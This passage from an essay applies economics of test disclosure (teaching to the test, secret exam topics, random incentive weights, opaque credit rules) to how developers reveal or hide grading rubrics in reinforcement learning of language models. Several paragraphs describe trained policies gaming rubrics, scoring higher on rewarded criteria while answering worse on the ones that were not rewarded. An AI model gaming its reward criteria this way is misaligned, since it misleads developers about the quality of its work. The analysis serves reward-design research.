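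Jacob had individual students' scores going back to 1990. He looked for a sudden break from the earlier trend, adjusted for changes in the student population, and compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities. Reading and math scores on the Iowa test rose sharply, by much more than the earlier trend or the other cities' results would have predicted. Scores on a low-stakes state exam showed no comparable jump.

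Results on individual questions help explain the difference. In mathematics, students improved most on computation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasizes, and little if at all on estimation, data interpretation and multi-step problems. In reading, they improved about equally across skills, but most on questions near the end of the test, which suggests that they kept trying longer. Science and social studies scores rose more slowly than reading and mathematics scores, and schools placed more students in special education or otherwise excluded them from testing. Classroom cheating also increased, but it could explain only a tiny part of the gains.

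Chicago had used the Iowa test for years before the policy began, so the policy mainly changed the stakes, not what schools knew about the test. The study shows how people respond to strong incentives on a familiar test, but not how much disclosure adds. In this respect it resembles hidden-rubric training, in which a model learns recurring criteria from its rewards. The damage was milder in Chicago, where scores on the state exam only failed to show a gain, than in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the model lost more than half of its score on the physicians' criteria.

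### When to announce what an exam covers

Teaching to the test may still be better than the alternative. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, considers the argument that many students would benefit from learning even just the tested material, and compares the problem with deterring speeding. If police have only a few cars for a long road, drivers face a small chance of a fine at any point. When drivers gain little from speeding, this chance may slow them down everywhere, so the police should keep the cars' locations secret. When drivers gain a lot, it deters nobody, and the police do better to announce the locations and at least slow the traffic there.

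In an exam, the cost of learning plays the role of the gain from speeding. Suppose a course has n equally useful topics and the exam covers k of them. A student gains v for each exam topic she knows, and it costs her c to learn a topic. If she cares only about the exam, she will learn:

announced: the k exam topics if c < v, otherwise nothing

secret: all n topics if c < v × k ÷ n, otherwise nothing

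Suppose a course has ten topics, the exam covers three, and knowing an exam topic is worth ten hours of work to a student. If the teacher announces nothing, each topic has a 30 percent chance of being on the exam, so learning it is worth three hours. If the teacher names five topics and says the exam will cover three of them, learning each of the five is worth six hours. The table shows how many topics a student learns.

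| Hours needed to learn a topic | Three exam topics announced | Shortlist of five announced | Nothing announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the exam topics are secret, students who need two hours to learn a topic learn all of them, while students who need five hours learn none. In a class split evenly between the two groups, students learn five topics on average whether the teacher keeps the topics secret or announces the shortlist. Lazear concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult.

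The teacher could also double the value of each exam topic or put six topics on the exam instead of three. Either change makes a secret topic worth six hours of study, so the five-hour student learns all ten topics without any announcement. Longer exams take up students' and teachers' time, which is one reason schools test only a sample. A model can usually check a long list of criteria at modest cost, so developers can often make a rubric more complete instead of hiding which part of it counts.

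For a policy, the closest equivalent to the effort of learning is a length penalty. Suppose a hidden rubric rewards three of ten useful points, picked at random, and each is worth a third of the reward. Including a point then adds 0.1 to the reward on average. If the penalty for the extra words is 0.05 per point, the best answer covers all ten points. If it is 0.2, the best answer is empty, while a policy that can see the rubric would still cover the three listed points. A strong length penalty therefore strengthens the case for disclosure.

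The exploration problem and the ten-aspect example point the same way as Lazear's conclusion: disclosure helps most when good work is hard to produce.

### Random weights and balanced effort

An examiner can also reveal all the criteria but hide how much each one will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for unpredictable tests to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would have to study every part of a field if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. When *U.S. News* published the weights it used to rank law schools, some schools cut their full-time places to raise median test scores or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

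In the model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, but only he knows which one. His cost of effort is:

½ × (effort on easier task + λ × effort on harder task)²

Here λ is greater than 1 and measures how much harder the second task is. The employer benefits most when the worker divides his effort evenly, but can only measure the results of each task with random error.

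If both tasks pay the same known rate, the worker puts all his effort into the easier one. The employer could fix this by paying λ times as much for the harder task, but doesn't know which one is harder. Letting the worker choose between two contracts doesn't help, because he prefers the one that pays more for the task he finds easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of open contracts with fixed rates can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

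Their solution is to choose the rates by a coin toss. One task will pay β per unit of measured output and the other only k times as much, and the worker doesn't know which is which until he has done the work. A worker who does only the easier task risks being paid at the lower rate. If he dislikes risk, he can protect himself by doing some of each. As long as he does both tasks, the difference between his efforts is:

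effort on easier task − effort on harder task = ln[(λ − k) ÷ (1 − kλ)] ÷ [rβ(1 − k)]

The worker's aversion to risk is r. The table applies the model to a harder task that takes 20 percent more effort (λ = 1.2), with β = 1 and k = 0, so only the task chosen by the coin toss pays.

| Risk aversion (r) | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
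| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A worker who doesn't mind risk ignores the harder task, as he would if both tasks paid the same known rate. A very cautious worker divides his effort almost evenly between the two tasks.

The employer has to pay the worker extra for accepting the risk. With r = 4 and the measurement error from one of the article's numerical examples, the coin toss costs the employer about 20 percent more than an open contract that pays equally for both tasks and requires the same total effort. Almost all the increase comes from basing pay on one imprecise measurement instead of two. If the employer gives the neglected task twice the weight of the other, the better balance raises the benefit from the worker's efforts by about a third, which more than covers the extra cost.

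Ederer and colleagues show that disclosing the weights is better than hiding them if the employer knows which task the worker finds harder, the worker is not risk-averse enough, or the employer doesn't value balance enough. Random weights work best when the two tasks differ only slightly in difficulty, because a little risk is then enough to balance the worker's efforts. With many tasks, the employer can also save on measurement by rewarding a random subset of them. The best subset is smaller when the employer values balance more.

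The balancing effect is unlikely to carry over to a policy, because ordinary reinforcement learning increases the average reward regardless of risk. A policy trained with random weights is therefore like the worker in the first row of the table. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't train the policy to choose a safe score over a gamble with the same average. The random subsets in *Rubric Dropout* may still make a rubric harder to learn, but they add no incentive to balance the criteria.

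Developers can also measure how often a policy meets each criterion and openly give more weight to the ones it neglects, whereas the employer can't tell which task the worker finds harder.

Developers can also use a more complicated reward. Ederer and colleagues consider only contracts with simple fixed rates, partly because complicated ones are hard for workers to understand. They note that without this restriction, an open contract could give the worker the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost. A policy doesn't need to understand its reward formula, so developers can reward balance directly, for instance by giving diminishing returns for improving on a single criterion, as Huang and colleagues did.

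### Keeping a decision rule secret

Secrecy can also hurt the people who deserve to succeed. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in lending. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people try to satisfy by changing how they look on paper. For example, a loan applicant might open several credit cards to improve a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. Lenders can allow for this by requiring a higher score.

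Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose true score is at least 600, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 50 points. The lender sets the bar at 650. If applicants know the bar, those with a true score of at least 600 can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

Suppose the lender hides the bar and applicants believe it is 640. Those with true scores between 600 and 640 raise their scores to exactly 640 and fail. Those between 640 and 650 think they already qualify, so they do nothing and also fail. Because of their 10-point error, the lender rejects every qualified applicant with a true score below 650. If applicants believed the bar was 660, only those between 600 and 610 would lose out, because they would think the bar was out of reach.

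Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as:

error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule − error rate when they respond to the actual rule

Publishing the rule can reduce the lender's mistakes, but it can also increase them, because people's wrong guesses about a hidden rule sometimes happen to cancel out the rule's errors.

To estimate the price of opacity in practice, the researchers used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending platform. They simulated applicants who learned about a secret rule from other people's results and then adjusted their own details. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few results, and still about 4 when they saw 4,096. When applicants had few results to learn from, the secret rule rejected about half of the qualified applicants whom a public rule would have approved. People with few social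 connections, who had fewer results to learn from, were harmed most. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that fully releasing a classifier can reduce its errors when people respond strategically.

This result supports publishing a rule designed with gaming in mind. Few rubrics are designed for a policy that can read them and learn the easiest way to meet them, so disclosing an ordinary rubric could do more harm than good. The lender's errors also depend on a cutoff, since an applicant one point short gets nothing. Most rubric rewards give partial credit, so a policy loses little reward for a near miss. The problem would be more serious for rewards that require an answer to meet every criterion in a group.

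### How a policy differs from a student

Ghalme and colleagues point out that people can often work out a secret rule from its results. In Germany, a project collected credit data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring system. A policy has far more evidence than a borrower or a student. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each medical policy wrote 153,600 scored answers during training. A student who wrote one graded essay a week, 40 weeks a year, for twelve years would write 480.

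The case for secrecy in Lazear's model depends on students not knowing which topics will count, so it is weaker when they can infer the topics from past exams. If the same three of ten topics appeared every year, students would soon stop studying the other seven, even if the teacher announced nothing. Hiding a rubric has the same weakness when its criteria recur.

A student, however, can learn much more than a policy from a single criterion. A student who reads that an essay should consider counterarguments can ask the teacher what this means and apply the advice to the next essay. A policy that receives only a score may need thousands of answers to learn the same thing, if it ever does. Keeping rare or difficult criteria secret may therefore hinder a policy's learning more than a student's.

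Students also have reasons to learn besides the grade, such as interest in the subject or the need to use it later, and these may limit how much they neglect whatever the rubric leaves out. In rubric training, the main limits are the ones developers add, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Schools also have reasons for disclosure that don't depend on results. Grant Wiggins, an influential advocate of rubrics in the 1990s, opposed secrecy in assessment on moral grounds. A teacher might reasonably share a rubric to be fair, even if it didn't improve students' work, but developers would need evidence that showing a model its rubric improves its answers.

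How teachers use rubrics may be a better guide for developers than the average effect. In the successful cases that Jonsson and colleagues identified, students produced work, received feedback, and then revised the work. Putting the whole rubric in every prompt skips the first attempt. RISE-RL is closer to the classroom sequence because it shows criteria only after an unaided attempt.
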